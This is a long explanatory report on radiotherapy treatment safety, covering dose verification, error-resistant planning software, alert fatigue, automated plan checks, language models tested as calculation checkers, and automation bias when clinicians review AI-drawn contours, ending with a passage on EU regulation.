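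Researchers still disagree about whether a department can entirely give up measurement before treatment. Barnes thinks it can, if it recalculates every plan in three dimensions, checks the transfer of data and tests the machine's moving parts properly. Chatchumnan and colleagues conclude that recalculation cannot replace measurement for their proton plans, and Task Group 219 also advises against relying on recalculation alone. Barnes concedes that someone still needs to list the important ways each part of the process can fail and show that the new checks would detect them. Until then, the evidence favours recalculating every plan with outside beam data and measuring where a technique is new or unusually complex.

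### When two figures disagree

Recalculating or measuring the dose is no use if staff respond to a difference between the plan and the check by adjusting the check, as they did in Edinburgh. Johnston's remedy was to recheck both figures, and the safest way to do that is to hold the plan and derive them again from the prescription.

Someone who produced neither figure should recalculate the dose, ideally before seeing either one. That person writes down the total dose, the number of sessions and the share each beam has to deliver, then calculates the monitor units from these. In Edinburgh, writing down each beam's share would have shown that the original entry for each beam in RadCalc was right.

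The ratio between the figures often points to the cause, as the factor of two did in Edinburgh. A factor equal to the daily dose in gray suggests that someone multiplied by that dose twice, as in Glasgow. A factor of 1.67 results from reading a decimal fraction of a minute as seconds, as the physicist in Costa Rica did.

Smaller differences need a different test, because nobody can work out an intensity-modulated plan by hand. If staff suspect that lung or metal explains a 6% difference, they can recalculate the plan on a uniform phantom, as Li and Price did with 11 of their plans. If the difference disappears, tissue density is probably the explanation, but the physicist still has to decide which program handles it better. If the difference remains, the next step is to run the plan on the machine and measure the dose with a detector suited to the beam's size. The patient's treatment should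 wait until someone can explain the difference.

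## How can software be designed so that a wrong dose is harder to accept?

Plan review, recalculation and measurement come after the software has produced a wrong figure. Designers can act earlier by changing what the software accepts and shows. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it, ranks the options in an order taken from ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. Designs that remove the hazard come first, followed by protective measures such as interlocks and alerts. Manuals and training come last because they depend on people remembering them or looking them up.

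### Refusing a bad entry

The strongest measure is to make an invalid entry impossible, because this doesn't depend on the planner suspecting an error or knowing why the entry is dangerous. In Panama the program accepted an outline that crossed itself and gave no warning. Software can test for this by comparing each edge of the outline with every edge it doesn't adjoin. An outline with 40 points needs 740 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly. If two edges cross, the program doesn't calculate a time, and the planner has to trace the block again.

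Designers can also remove options that people might select by mistake, as the FDA suggests. In Épinal, operators picked metal wedges from a list when they meant to use dynamic ones. Hiding the metal wedges for that technique would have stopped the error. In New York, an interlock could have prevented the beam from turning on for a plan that was missing its leaf instructions.

Hard limits can backfire, though. The Panama physicists invented their shortcut because the program accepted only four blocks. When software prevents a treatment that a doctor has asked for, staff look for a workaround, which may be more dangerous. The FDA wants manufacturers to test each safety measure for new hazards of this kind.

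Permitted ranges are a weaker safeguard. The program rejects any number outside set bounds, which stops gross slips such as typing 600 Gy instead of 60. But the range has to include every value a patient might need, so many wrong entries also fall inside it. The prototype in the study by Court and colleagues accepted both the 3 mm margin and the 66 Gy prescription because they were within its permitted ranges.

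### Setting a default and guarding it

A default fills in the hospital's usual value, so most users never type one. Suppose 95% of patients need the standard margin and staff mistype 1% of the margins they enter. Without a default, 1% of plans would have a wrong margin. A default cuts typing errors to 0.05% of plans, because staff type a margin for only 5% of patients. But staff will sometimes leave the default in place for a patient who needs a different margin. If they do this for one in ten of those patients, another 0.5% of plans will be wrong, for a total of about 0.55%.

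In this invented example, the default nearly halves the errors, but all the remaining errors affect unusual patients. A mistake in the default would be much worse because, like wrong beam data, it would affect every standard patient. A hospital should therefore check its defaults as carefully as it checks a new machine.

The program can also ask for confirmation when someone changes a default, while the form is still open and a slip is easy to correct. In Edinburgh, if RadCalc had required a reason and recorded the user's name, someone would have had to explain why each of two beams should deliver the whole daily dose.

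After reviewers did so badly at spotting wrong margins, the participants in the study by Court and colleagues discussed what might work better. They made six proposals, in rough order of likely effectiveness:

1. Each hospital sets its own default margins.
2. An alert appears when a user changes a default, with a reminder that margin errors are hard to catch later.
3. Reviewers get a checklist of high-risk items.
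4. Software verifies the margins in the hospital's own planning system.
5. Training teaches users what review can and can't catch.
6. The user guide carries warnings.

The developers are adding the first two to the software. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether any of the six reduces margin errors in this system.

There is a good case for ranking automatic verification above the checklist, because a checklist can remind reviewers to look at the margins but doesn't make them easier to measure. Software could ignore differences of about 1 mm and still flag the 3 mm shortfall on most sides of the prostate.

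### Comparing the figure and showing the working

Software can compare a new figure with those from similar past plans and flag an unusual one, as the inspector of the Scottish accidents suggested. Nusrat (2026) tested a crude version of this check in *MedPhysBench*, a benchmark of medical physics calculations, some with planted errors. The check did no calculation of its own and flagged any answer outside the middle 95% of correct answers to the same type of problem. It caught 37% of the planted errors and flagged 5% of the correct answers.

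That is a poor result, given that more than half of the planted errors changed the answer by over 20%. Many of the wrong answers would have been normal for a different patient. A department that compares only similar treatments, such as two-beam neck treatments with each other, would have a narrower normal range and should do better.

A program can also show how it reached a figure. If RadCalc's screen had displayed "400 cGy a day ÷ 2 beams = 200 cGy per beam", the Edinburgh staff could have seen the missing step. In Glasgow, a label reading "monitor units for 1.75 Gy" next to the number might have stopped the second planner from multiplying it again.

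But seeing the working can also make a checker more accepting. Nusrat gave language models either a colleague's full working or only the final answer. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, caught 83% of the errors with the working and 97% without it. Removing the working also raised its false alarms from 5% to 25%, so the main effect was that it objected more readily. People may react differently, but neat working could plausibly reassure them too.

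### Why warnings fail

An on-screen warning does not correct a wrong figure, so someone still has to act on it. *RO-ILS Case Study 01*, from the American Society for Radiation Oncology's national incident learning system, describes a warning that nearly failed. A patient was being treated at two sites, and the neck needed fewer sessions than the other site. The neck went untreated one day because the record-and-verify software crashed. Staff had also scheduled both sites to finish on the same date, which gave one of them one session too many.

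The software warned the therapists that they were about to exceed the prescribed dose. One of them thought the missed treatment had caused the alert and wanted to override it. The other was uneasy and called a physicist, who stopped treatment of that site.

The first therapist's explanation was reasonable, since something odd had happened to the schedule. A dated list of the sessions already delivered would have let the therapists check that explanation immediately. The warning also came at a bad time, when the patient was ready for treatment. ASTRO asks whether the software could have prevented the extra session from being scheduled, or at least warned someone earlier.

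Poorly worded messages are another problem. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, links a reported rise in treatment errors to messages that operators misunderstood, often because programmers had written them in technical language (*Guidance on error and warning messages for software used in radiotherapy*, 2019). A good message explains what happened, why it happened and what to do about it. The IEC also warns that "message overload" makes people more likely to ignore critical information, and advises manufacturers to design out an error before writing a message about it.

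Automated checks can overload reviewers with minor errors. Semeniuk and Wroe ran their chart-checking program on 463 plans before physicists reviewed them, and it found at least one error in 48.6%. Most of the errors were minor. In October 2024 they added a rule comparing the scheduled imaging with the prescription, and the share of plans with errors rose from about 25% to about 55%. The program's report marks every failed item in red, whether it is a mismatch in the imaging schedule or a wrong dose.

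Few published figures seem to exist on how often radiotherapy staff override alerts. As a rough comparison, medical students in the prescribing experiment overrode about 8% of correct warnings and 36% of false ones. But the researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate. Radiographers who see mostly false alarms would probably override more warnings, including correct ones.

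A warning in the manual is the weakest safeguard, and the one in Multidata's manual didn't prevent the overdoses in Panama. The FDA still wants manufacturers to include such warnings wherever the design can't rule out the mistake.

### The standards for planning software

The third edition of IEC 62083, the international safety standard for treatment planning systems, replaced the 2009 version in December 2025. IEC (2025) lists bad input data, improper use of correct output and the limits of the program's own mathematics among the hazards. A manufacturer that follows the standard therefore can't treat data entry as purely the hospital's problem. The standard also covers software for contouring, plan review and quality assurance, including checking programs.

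IEC's *Medical device software* (2025) has clauses that correspond to several of the measures above, covering data limits, changes to a prescription, the correctness of data transfer and the history of approved items. The new edition also introduces a check that the planning system and the treatment machine use the same value for the dose delivered per monitor unit. On machines that support it, the check can run before any treatment. It applies to standard reference conditions, so it could detect a calibration mismatch but would probably have missed the Toulouse error, which affected only very small beams.

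A second standard, the usability standard IEC 62366, covers how manufacturers should identify the mistakes users are likely to make and design against them. The developers of the Radiation Planning Assistant, the system that Court and colleagues used, followed this standard and tested the interface extensively, but a user could still enter the wrong margin.

Usability tests can also miss rare mistakes. The FDA recommends a final test with at least 15 people from each group of intended users, working without coaching. If one user in ten makes a certain mistake, a test of 15 people has a 79% chance of showing it. If one in 100 makes it, the chance is 14%. Such a test would probably not have revealed the Panama shortcut, which the physicists invented after seven years with the program.

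### Automated plan checks

An automated plan check tests a plan against a list of rules and flags departures before a person reviews the plan. A typical rule compares two numbers, such as the monitor units in the planning system and those in the delivery system. Dewhurst, Lowe and colleagues (2015) point out in *AutoLock* that people find such comparisons slow and difficult, while a computer does them easily.

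*Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy using automated plan check* (Liu, Bush and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Stanford team drew its rules from the department's incident reports, its physics checklist and the Task Group 275 tables. The team gave priority to the failures with the highest risk scores. In the published debate on automation, Clouser counts 109 of the 171 possible review items as at least partly checkable by software.

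Some checks run inside the planning system, where a planner can correct a mistake before anyone else sees the plan. The tool in *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* (Covington, Chen and colleagues, 2016) shows the automatic results and the items still to be checked by hand on one screen. Semeniuk and Wroe's program also runs inside the planning system, but it compares the plan with a report from the delivery system's database. It checks more than 50 items, including wedges, beam angles and monitor units, in about ten seconds.

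A check like theirs could have found the missing wedges in Auckland if someone had run it after they disappeared. It reads a copy of the database that normally updates every 30 minutes, so it could miss a very recent change. The copy also lacks leaf positions, the kind of data that went missing in New York, so a person still has to check those.

Physicists can use the time they save to judge whether the contours make sense, the images line up and the planner used the right CT scan. Semeniuk and Wroe suggest that machine learning could eventually take over some of the work on contours and image alignment. For now, their program leaves most of it to people.

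The Cleveland Clinic in Ohio has used an automated plan check since 2014. Its 20 to 25 rules flag problems such as beam angles the machine can't deliver. The clinic's *Automated Screening Reduces Errors in Radiation Treatment Planning* (2019) gives percentages that imply about 58 planning errors in 2014 and 44 in 2015, and it reports 18 in 2016, 46 in 2017 and 33 in 2018. Errors rose in 2017 when the department replaced five of its six treatment machines and had to change how it planned, then fell as staff revised the rules. The most serious errors fell from 14 in 2014 to 3 in 2015 and never rose above 5 again.

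The pattern suggests that the program helped and that its rules had gone out of date by 2017. However, the figures include only errors that got past the planner and the program and that a therapist then noticed and reported, so they leave out any error that reached a patient unnoticed. The number would also have fallen if therapists had come to trust the program and looked less carefully. The article doesn't give the number of plans in each year, so readers can't calculate a rate.

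Other changes may also have contributed. Xia, LaHurd and colleagues (2020) report in *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* that the clinic gradually introduced standard plan documents and a checklist alongside the program, and made the program compulsory.

Berry, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency and safety increases after the implementation of a multi‐institutional automated plan*, used a more informative method at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. Reviewers timed themselves and recorded every problem that they or the automated checking program found, in 187 plan checks before the program was introduced and 186 afterwards. The researchers reported gains in both efficiency and safety, but this method can't reveal errors that both the reviewer and the program missed.

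### Language models as checkers

Rule-based programs need information in fixed fields. Chen, who argued against full automation in the debate with Clouser, notes that a record of earlier radiotherapy may exist only as a faxed letter, and that if someone forgets to tick the box, a program will proceed as if the patient had never had radiotherapy. Language models can read free text, so they might find information that these programs miss. Researchers have also begun using them to evaluate whole plans, as in *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System for Evaluating Radiotherapy Treatment Plans* (2025).

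Nusrat tested 12 models on the narrower job of finding errors in calculations. Half the answers the models checked were correct, and half had one planted error. The table gives results for the simple range check and for five of the models when they were given only a colleague's final answer. The last column applies those rates to a setting where one calculation in 100 is wrong.

| Checker | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that would be right |
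|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 2% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 11% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 25% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90% | 85% | 1% |
| Range check only | 37% | 5% | 7% |

Even with Claude Opus 5.5, about four in five alarms would be false. GPT-6.1 Sol did better, catching 97% of errors and raising no false alarms on 150 correct answers. But 150 answers are too few to show that its alarms would nearly always be right in a clinic.

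Acting on a false alarm could also do harm, because every time Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly flagged one of these answers, it also proposed a wrong value to replace the correct one.

Like human checkers, models that could do a calculation correctly also sometimes accepted someone else's wrong answer. In a separate test, Nusrat left out the inverse-square correction, an omission that raised the monitor units by roughly 3% to 6.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations, yet accepted 6 of 20 answers that lacked it. GPT-6 Luna applied it in 17 of 20, but was one of three weaker models that each accepted at least 16 of 20 faulty worksheets.

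Nusrat's benchmark gave all the models correct inputs, so it didn't test cases where someone had copied a wrong depth or prescription into the calculation. For a known formula, an ordinary program is a better checker because it does the same arithmetic every time. Language models are more promising for the notes and letters that such programs can't use, but the benchmark doesn't test them on those.

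### Testing the checking program

Staff can also come to trust a checking program without question. Chen worries that physicists who rely on one will be out of practice when a new technique makes the program's rules obsolete. Semeniuk and Wroe advise against giving trainees access to their program from the first day, because the trainees may never learn to check a plan themselves.

A department can check that the program still works by running it on a set of test plans whenever the software, a machine or a planning technique changes. Some of the plans contain known errors, and others are correct, to expose false alarms. If the Cleveland Clinic had added test plans for its new machines in 2017, it might have found the gaps in its rules before the therapists did.

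Someone who did not write the rules should invent some of the test cases. Cases from past incidents aren't enough, because the people who write the rules usually have the same incidents in mind, and as Chen puts it, "you cannot catch an error that you did not foresee". With language models, the test cases may also end up in the training data. Nusrat guards against this by generating the test from a secret key, so that a new key produces a new set of cases.

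A fixed rule that catches a test error once will catch the same error again, but a language model may not, so it must be tested on many more cases. If a model catches all of 20 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. It would have to catch about 300 in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

The answers to the test cases need checking too. After running the models, Nusrat found that some of the benchmark's radiation-shielding problems differed from the official guidance or left a factor unspecified. Twelve answers marked wrong had followed that guidance.

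To also test the reviewers who read the program's report, a department could occasionally give them a plan with an error outside the program's rules, such as the wrong CT scan, along with a report in which every item has passed. If they miss more of these errors than they do without a report, the program is making them less careful.

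## Does AI contouring and planning make overtrust worse?

In many departments, software now outlines the organs and sometimes the target. It may also predict the dose a good plan should achieve, or build the whole plan. Clinicians then review and approve work they once did themselves. If they approve a wrong outline, the treatment can be wrong even if every later dose calculation is correct.

### From drawing to approving

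Contouring software learns from scans that clinicians have already outlined, then marks the same structures on a new patient's scan. Organs are easier to contour than tumours because they vary far less from one person to the next, as De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*. The doctor also has to include nearby tissue that may hold microscopic disease, which together with the tumour makes up the clinical target volume (CTV). The PTV adds its margin around the CTV. Parts of the CTV's edge are a matter of judgement because no scan shows microscopic disease.

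Radiation oncologists use auto-contouring software more for organs than for targets. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Auto-Contouring in Residency* cites a survey in which about half of radiation oncologists used it for organs at least half the time, but only about 3% used it for targets. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 specialists in German-speaking countries, about two thirds reported using AI contouring routinely.

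Baroudi and colleagues describe two main approaches in planning software. Some programs learn from earlier patients' plans and predict the dose distribution a new patient's anatomy should allow. Others follow fixed rules that imitate a human planner.

The Radiation Planning Assistant combines all the steps. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version for cervical cancer. A doctor fills in a form and staff approve the CT scan. The program then finds the marks on the patient's skin, outlines the body and the pelvic bones, shapes four beams and calculates the dose. The next thing the doctor sees is the finished plan, as a PDF.

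AI contouring saves time. *OSAIRIS* (Constantinou, Hoole and Wong, 2025) reports that the open-source program of that name saved 30 minutes per head-and-neck patient at hospitals testing it, or 67%, which implies a fall from about 45 minutes to 15. But someone approving an outline can scroll through it without studying the scan to decide where each line goes, as they would have to if they drew it themselves. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review of the field, also points out that AI contours look complete and plausible when the doctor first sees them.

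### A correct dose to the wrong outline

Suppose a tumour extends 1 cm higher than the software's outline, and the doctor approves the outline. With a 5 mm margin, the top 5 mm of the tumour lies outside the PTV. The planner has no reason to keep the dose up there and lets it fall to 40 Gy, where the prescription is 60 Gy. A second program uses the same scan and beams and also gets 40 Gy. A phantom measurement matches the calculation. The plan summary shows excellent PTV coverage because the missed part of the tumour is outside the PTV.

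*Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a plan's measured dose to the target depends on the outline used to assess it. The researchers made 70 Gy plans for nine patients using outlines agreed by a panel of experts, then assessed the same plans on AI outlines that an oncologist had edited. On average, 95% of the PTV received at least 69.95 Gy on the experts' outlines and at least 58.95 Gy on the edited AI outlines. When the researchers made new plans for the edited outlines, this minimum rose to 70.56 Gy.

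The new plans met the hospital's criteria, but this is less reassuring than Arjmandi and colleagues suggest, because a planner who aims at an outline will usually cover it even if it is in the wrong place. To judge safety, we need to know how much dose the new plans would give to the experts' outlines, and the study reports only the reverse comparison.

Hand-drawn outlines cause the same problem. The first oncologist's outlines did even worse on the original plans: the dose averaged 46.25 Gy and varied enormously between patients.

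### Why staff edit less as time goes on

A department can measure how much its staff change the software's outlines by storing the automatic version and comparing it with the final one. The usual score is the surface Dice coefficient, the share of the two surfaces that lie within a set distance of each other. A score of 1 means little or no editing.

In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues report a pilot study of more than 400 patients at the German Oncology Center in Cyprus in 2023 and 2024. Four radiographers edited the organ contours drawn by the software. For 13 of 14 structures, they edited less in routine use than staff had during commissioning, when the department tested the software before clinical use. For the brain, one radiographer still made similar corrections and the other three made fewer.

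In July 2024 the researchers showed the radiographers their results. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which means that person was editing much more. Doolan and colleagues read this as reduced automation bias, but the radiographer could also have edited more because they knew their edits were being counted. The study didn't test whether the extra edits made the outlines more accurate, and ten days is too short to show a lasting change. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring software.

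A larger audit, *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,255 patients and about 40 staff in London over 18 months. The share of outlines that staff left unchanged rose from 21.5% to 40%. Some of that rise came from changes to the software and to local practice rather than from overtrust. But when the researchers excluded the three organs affected by those changes, the share still rose, from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

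Staff said they had moved closer to the guidelines the software followed and had stopped making edits that couldn't affect the plan. For example, the software outlined the whole spinal canal, and staff stopped trimming the parts far from the target.

The scores partly support them. With the three organs excluded, the average surface Dice score hardly changed, even though many more outlines were left unedited. The score counted only differences over 3 mm, so staff seem mostly to have dropped small corrections and kept the large ones. They also still noticed gross failures. In one two-month period the software drew only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients, and the audit found that staff had corrected such faults or that the faults had no clinical effect. Mason and colleagues still think the overall fall in editing was probably partly automation bias and partly deliberate choice.

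More experienced doctors edited less in the reader study in *BAT-RM* (2026), which tested software for cervical cancer. Those with under ten years' experience edited an average of 1.7 slices per case, and those with at least 20 years edited 0.4. The most experienced doctors may have recognised which differences were harmless, or they may have been more willing to leave differences uncorrected.

More editing is not always better. *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO), describes a study at the Netherlands Cancer Institute in which Simões and colleagues had five radiation therapists judge one another's edited outlines without knowing whose they were. Poor ratings went to the therapist who had edited unusually little in one organ and to the one who had edited unusually heavily in another. Kamath's *Theme Correction* summarises an experiment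 in which experts judged how changes to an outline would affect the dose, and called 46% of the harmless changes "worse". A department that pushed its staff to edit more would therefore get many pointless edits along with the useful ones.

### What happens when the outline is wrong

To tell overtrust from good judgement, a researcher needs to know where the correct outline is, or at least what the same doctor would have drawn without help. Arjmandi and colleagues had both. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, outlined prostate patients by hand. Two months later they edited AI outlines of the same patients. The researchers compared everything with the expert panel's version using the ordinary Dice coefficient:

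Dice = 2 × shared volume ÷ (first volume + second volume)

Two 50 ml outlines that share 40 ml score 0.80. These are the averages for 25 patients:

| Structure | Oncologist | AI alone | Drawn by hand | AI, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | First | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Prostate | Second | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum | First | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Rectum | Second | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
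| Bladder | First | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Bladder | Second | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

For the prostate, editing closed about two thirds of the gap between the software's outline and the doctor's own. Both doctors had shown they could do better, so lack of skill doesn't explain the remaining gap. For the bladder, whose edge is easy to see, starting from the software's outline did no harm.

When the two doctors edited the AI's outlines, they also agreed more with each other, even as they moved further from the experts. Their prostate outlines scored 0.78 against each other when drawn by hand and 0.89 when edited from the AI version. Departments often count such agreement as a benefit, and it is one if the AI outline the doctors start from is good.

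Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias, but also consider that the doctors may have knowingly accepted outlines that were good enough. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody asked the doctors why they stopped editing. The evidence for any loss of accuracy is also fairly weak. The study included only two doctors and one program, and the prostate differences were barely statistically significant (p = 0.030 and 0.045) among dozens of such tests.

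A stronger experiment gave the same doctors better and worse versions of the same outline. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) studied bladder cancer treatment in which staff adapt the plan at each session. Guided by AI-drawn outlines of the bladder and rectum, software reshapes the earlier target outline to fit the new scan, and a doctor corrects the result.

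The researchers picked 13 small stretches of the target's edge where two such programs disagreed by more than 5 mm. They chose places near landmarks, such as the pubic bone, so they could work out where the edge really was. Thirteen doctors then corrected the outlines over three sessions without knowing which program had drawn them.

The quality of the starting outline strongly affected the corrected one. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that started worse was still worse after correction. On average, the doctors removed only 30% of the error, so a line that started 10 mm off ended up about 7 mm off. The best doctor removed 57% and the worst removed none. Doctors with more than two years' contouring experience did better, but only by about 12 percentage points.

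They made larger corrections to the worse outline in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but the corrections were still too small. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or position one sees.

Some of this caution could be rational. The scans used at each session can make it hard to see where the target ends. A doctor who is unsure should draw a line between the program's and their own estimate, giving more weight to whichever is usually closer. Leaving 70% of the program's error in place would be right for a doctor whose own estimates typically miss by about one and a half times as much as the program's. This rule works well on average, but it fails in the places Guberina and colleagues chose, where at least one program was badly wrong and a landmark could have shown the error.

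Having more doctors correct the same outline doesn't solve the problem. Merging all 13 doctors' corrected outlines into one still left 62% of the error, because everyone had started from the same line. Peer review of an AI outline has the same weakness if the second doctor sees only the first doctor's edited version.

The effect on dose was modest. Of the 13 pieces of true target that still lay outside the merged outline, 3 received less than 95% of the intended dose with a 3 mm margin, and only 1 did with a 7 mm margin. The missed pieces were small, typically 1.4% of the target, and errors that change from day to day would partly even out over a course. A large margin prevents most of the underdosing, but the purpose of adapting the plan daily is to make the margin smaller.

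Clinicians did better with errors that researchers had planted. In a "Mystery Shopping" test of OSAIRIS, Constantinou and colleagues found that clinicians removed 72% of the errors in head-and-neck outlines and 81% of those in prostate outlines. These outlines were of organs, which have clearer edges than the bladder target, and the test counted errors, whereas the bladder study measured distance. Even so, clinicians left 19% to 28% of the planted errors in place during a review meant to remove them, and anchoring appeared here too.

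These experiments are good evidence that a wrong AI outline shifts the final outline towards it. None of the three studies tested whether a person's draft has a weaker effect, and senior doctors may anchor just as strongly on a trainee's first draft. AI could still make the problem bigger in practice, because one program drafts the outlines for every patient in a department and repeats its errors, while trainees make different mistakes from one another.

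A department has to weigh this against the errors people make when they draw everything themselves. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) cites a five-centre trial in which 37 doctors outlined organs in the chest for 500 patients. The outlines agreed better with AI help than without it, and took much less time. For organs with clear edges, a doctor who accepts nearly everything the AI draws may still end up with better outlines than before, but overtrust is most worrying for targets.

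### Doctors and planners who hold back

Some clinicians trust automation too little. McIntosh and colleagues found in 2021 that doctors chose machine-made plans less often when the plans would be used to treat real patients. Harms, who argues against minimising human involvement in the published debate by Cardenas and colleagues, cites several prospective studies in which preference for AI plans fell between testing and clinical use. He also cites a study of breast plans in which planners adjusted 35% of the AI plans that had already met every goal.

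Cardenas replies with a study in which doctors compared manual and automatic plans without knowing which was which, and chose the automatic one for 29 of 30 patients. If doctors prefer automatic plans when they don't know the source but hesitate when they do, some of their caution is probably prejudice. But the studies involved different software and different cancers, and doctors have good reason to be more careful when a plan will be used to treat a patient.

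These doctors also had two plans to compare, whereas in routine work there is usually only one, and rejecting it means waiting for another. A doctor who preferred the human plan in a study could easily approve an AI plan when it is the only one available and time is short.

Planners were sceptical of automatic contouring a few years ago. In *Barriers and facilitators to clinical implementation of radiotherapy treatment planning automation*, Petragallo, Bardach and colleagues (2022) surveyed 34 Californian dosimetrists, the specialists who do most of the planning in many American clinics. Thirty said inaccuracy limited their use of automatic contouring, and 24 would rather contour from scratch. Most also enjoyed planning and worried about their jobs, so their opinions weren't only about accuracy. Many had used older software that copies outlines from a library of past patients.

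Attitudes have since become more positive. In *Contouring in transition*, 92% of those who used AI contouring found it helpful, and HospiMedica's *Radiotherapy Professionals Embrace AI as a Clinical Support Tool* (2026) reports that staff at five English centres were overwhelmingly positive about it. Better software explains at least part of this change. Neither survey measured whether people who like the software check it less. Skitka's students checked their aid too little even though they underrated it.

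### Where to put the person

Before hospitals used automatic planning, Kisling and colleagues tried to predict how it could go wrong. Three physicists and an oncologist went through the 30 steps of the cervical cancer workflow and found 68 possible failures with 113 causes. They gave each cause a risk number, using the same method as Task Group 275 did for ordinary planning.

The worst error was a wrong isocentre, caused by the program mistaking a stray wire for one of the marks on the skin. It scored 504 (7 × 9 × 8), where the 8 rated how likely the error was to escape notice. The team then added a guided manual check and a second algorithm that finds the marks in a different way and flags any disagreement. These checks cut the 8 to 5 and the total to 315. Across all the causes, they lowered the average score from 91 to 68 and the number of causes scoring 200 or more from 15 to 7.

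Two serious risks of human error did not change. A doctor might approve the plan without reviewing it properly (300), or might mean to change the standard prescription and forget (252). A forgotten change is hard to catch later because the prescription still looks normal.

The reductions are the team's estimates of how well its own checks would work, made without planting errors to test them. When Court and colleagues later planted errors in plans from the same system, reviewers did poorly at catching errors in margins.

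Thirty-one specialists at a workshop in Turin in October 2023 discussed where to place human oversight if software can go from scan to finished plan almost unaided, as some teams had already shown it could. At first the participants were reluctant to put the only check at the end. By the second day opinion had shifted, and some had concluded that "human intervention only makes things worse", according to ESTRO's *AI for the fully automated radiotherapy treatment chain* (2024). Their own risk exercise may have persuaded them, because the most severe mistake they identified in it was a person starting the wrong protocol.

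That argument is weaker than it seems. Someone still has to choose the protocol, and a pilot at the end is there partly to notice a wrong choice. A single check at the end also comes after the plan is built around the outlines, when a doctor has more reason to let a doubtful outline pass.

A working group from the workshop was more cautious. In *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?*, Callens, Malone and colleagues (2024) adapt aviation's levels of automation, which rank systems by how much they do on their own and what that leaves for people. As a department moves up the levels, its staff go from doing a task to supervising it. The group lists risks including complacency, overreliance, too much data, and attention that narrows to one thing. It recommends giving people and software complementary roles, with checklists and safety requirements for how they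 interact.

The group uses dose calculation and contouring as its examples. Staff can safely leave dose calculation to a computer because a second program can check the answer. Contouring has no equally good second answer to compare against, particularly for targets, so automating it to the same degree would mean relying more on the doctor's review.

### Remedies, tested and untested

Monitoring edit rates has the most practical experience behind it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) covers automation bias and monitoring after the software goes into use. The London audit showed that a script can track edit rates for a whole department, and it uncovered the oesophagus fault. The Cypriot pilot showed that feedback can change at least one person's behaviour. Neither showed that monitoring leads to more accurate outlines.

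The main difficulty is that an edit rate falls both when the software improves and when staff stop checking. To help tell these apart, a clinician could outline every twentieth patient by hand before opening the AI version. The department would then know how much the software's outlines usually differ from those its staff would draw. Edits much smaller than that difference would suggest anchoring. For head-and-neck patients, giving up OSAIRIS's 30-minute saving in one case out of 20 would add an average of 1.5 minutes per patient. Mason and colleagues suggested periodic hand contouring as a remedy but did not test it.

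Researchers have tested software that flags suspicious outlines, with mixed results. One tool described in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026) checked 213 CTV outlines that people had also reviewed. It caught 91% of the faulty ones but also flagged 38% of the acceptable ones. More than a third of the outlines in that test were faulty. If only 5% had been faulty, about eight in nine flags would have been false alarms.

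Another approach is to map where the software's contours are uncertain. In *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024) had a program draw each organ ten times with slightly different settings and measured where the versions differed. Two clinicians reviewed the slices in order of priority instead of from top to bottom. They found it tiring and confusing, and one partly went back to the normal order. A simulation with 42 patients suggested the method could save time if the department accepted some loss of quality. Uncertainty maps also miss any mistake that all ten versions share.

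Every remedy that relies on a person's judgement assumes that the person can still contour. In *Contouring in transition*, nearly half of the specialists worried that trainees would learn less anatomy, and 19 of the 34 Californian dosimetrists thought routine automation could weaken their planning skills. These fears are plausible, though they aren't measurements of lost skill. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* explains why losing skill would matter most in difficult cases, where the software is most likely to fail. The London department still makes new staff learn to contour by hand before they use the software. That should give them the skill at the start, but it won't maintain it after several years of approving the software's contours.

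## What do regulators require, and how often do errors still get through?

European and British law require hospitals to verify radiotherapy but largely let them choose the method. Professional bodies recommend particular checks, such as a second dose calculation, and a department that skips one may be ignoring good practice without breaking the law. The law is more specific about what a hospital must do after an error.

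### What the law requires

The EU's 2013 directive on radiation safety (2013/59/Euratom) requires governments to write laws that make hospitals plan each patient's treatment individually and verify its delivery appropriately. Hospitals must also study the risk of accidents in advance, record and analyse those that happen, and report significant ones to the authorities. The directive does not mention a second calculation or in vivo dosimetry.

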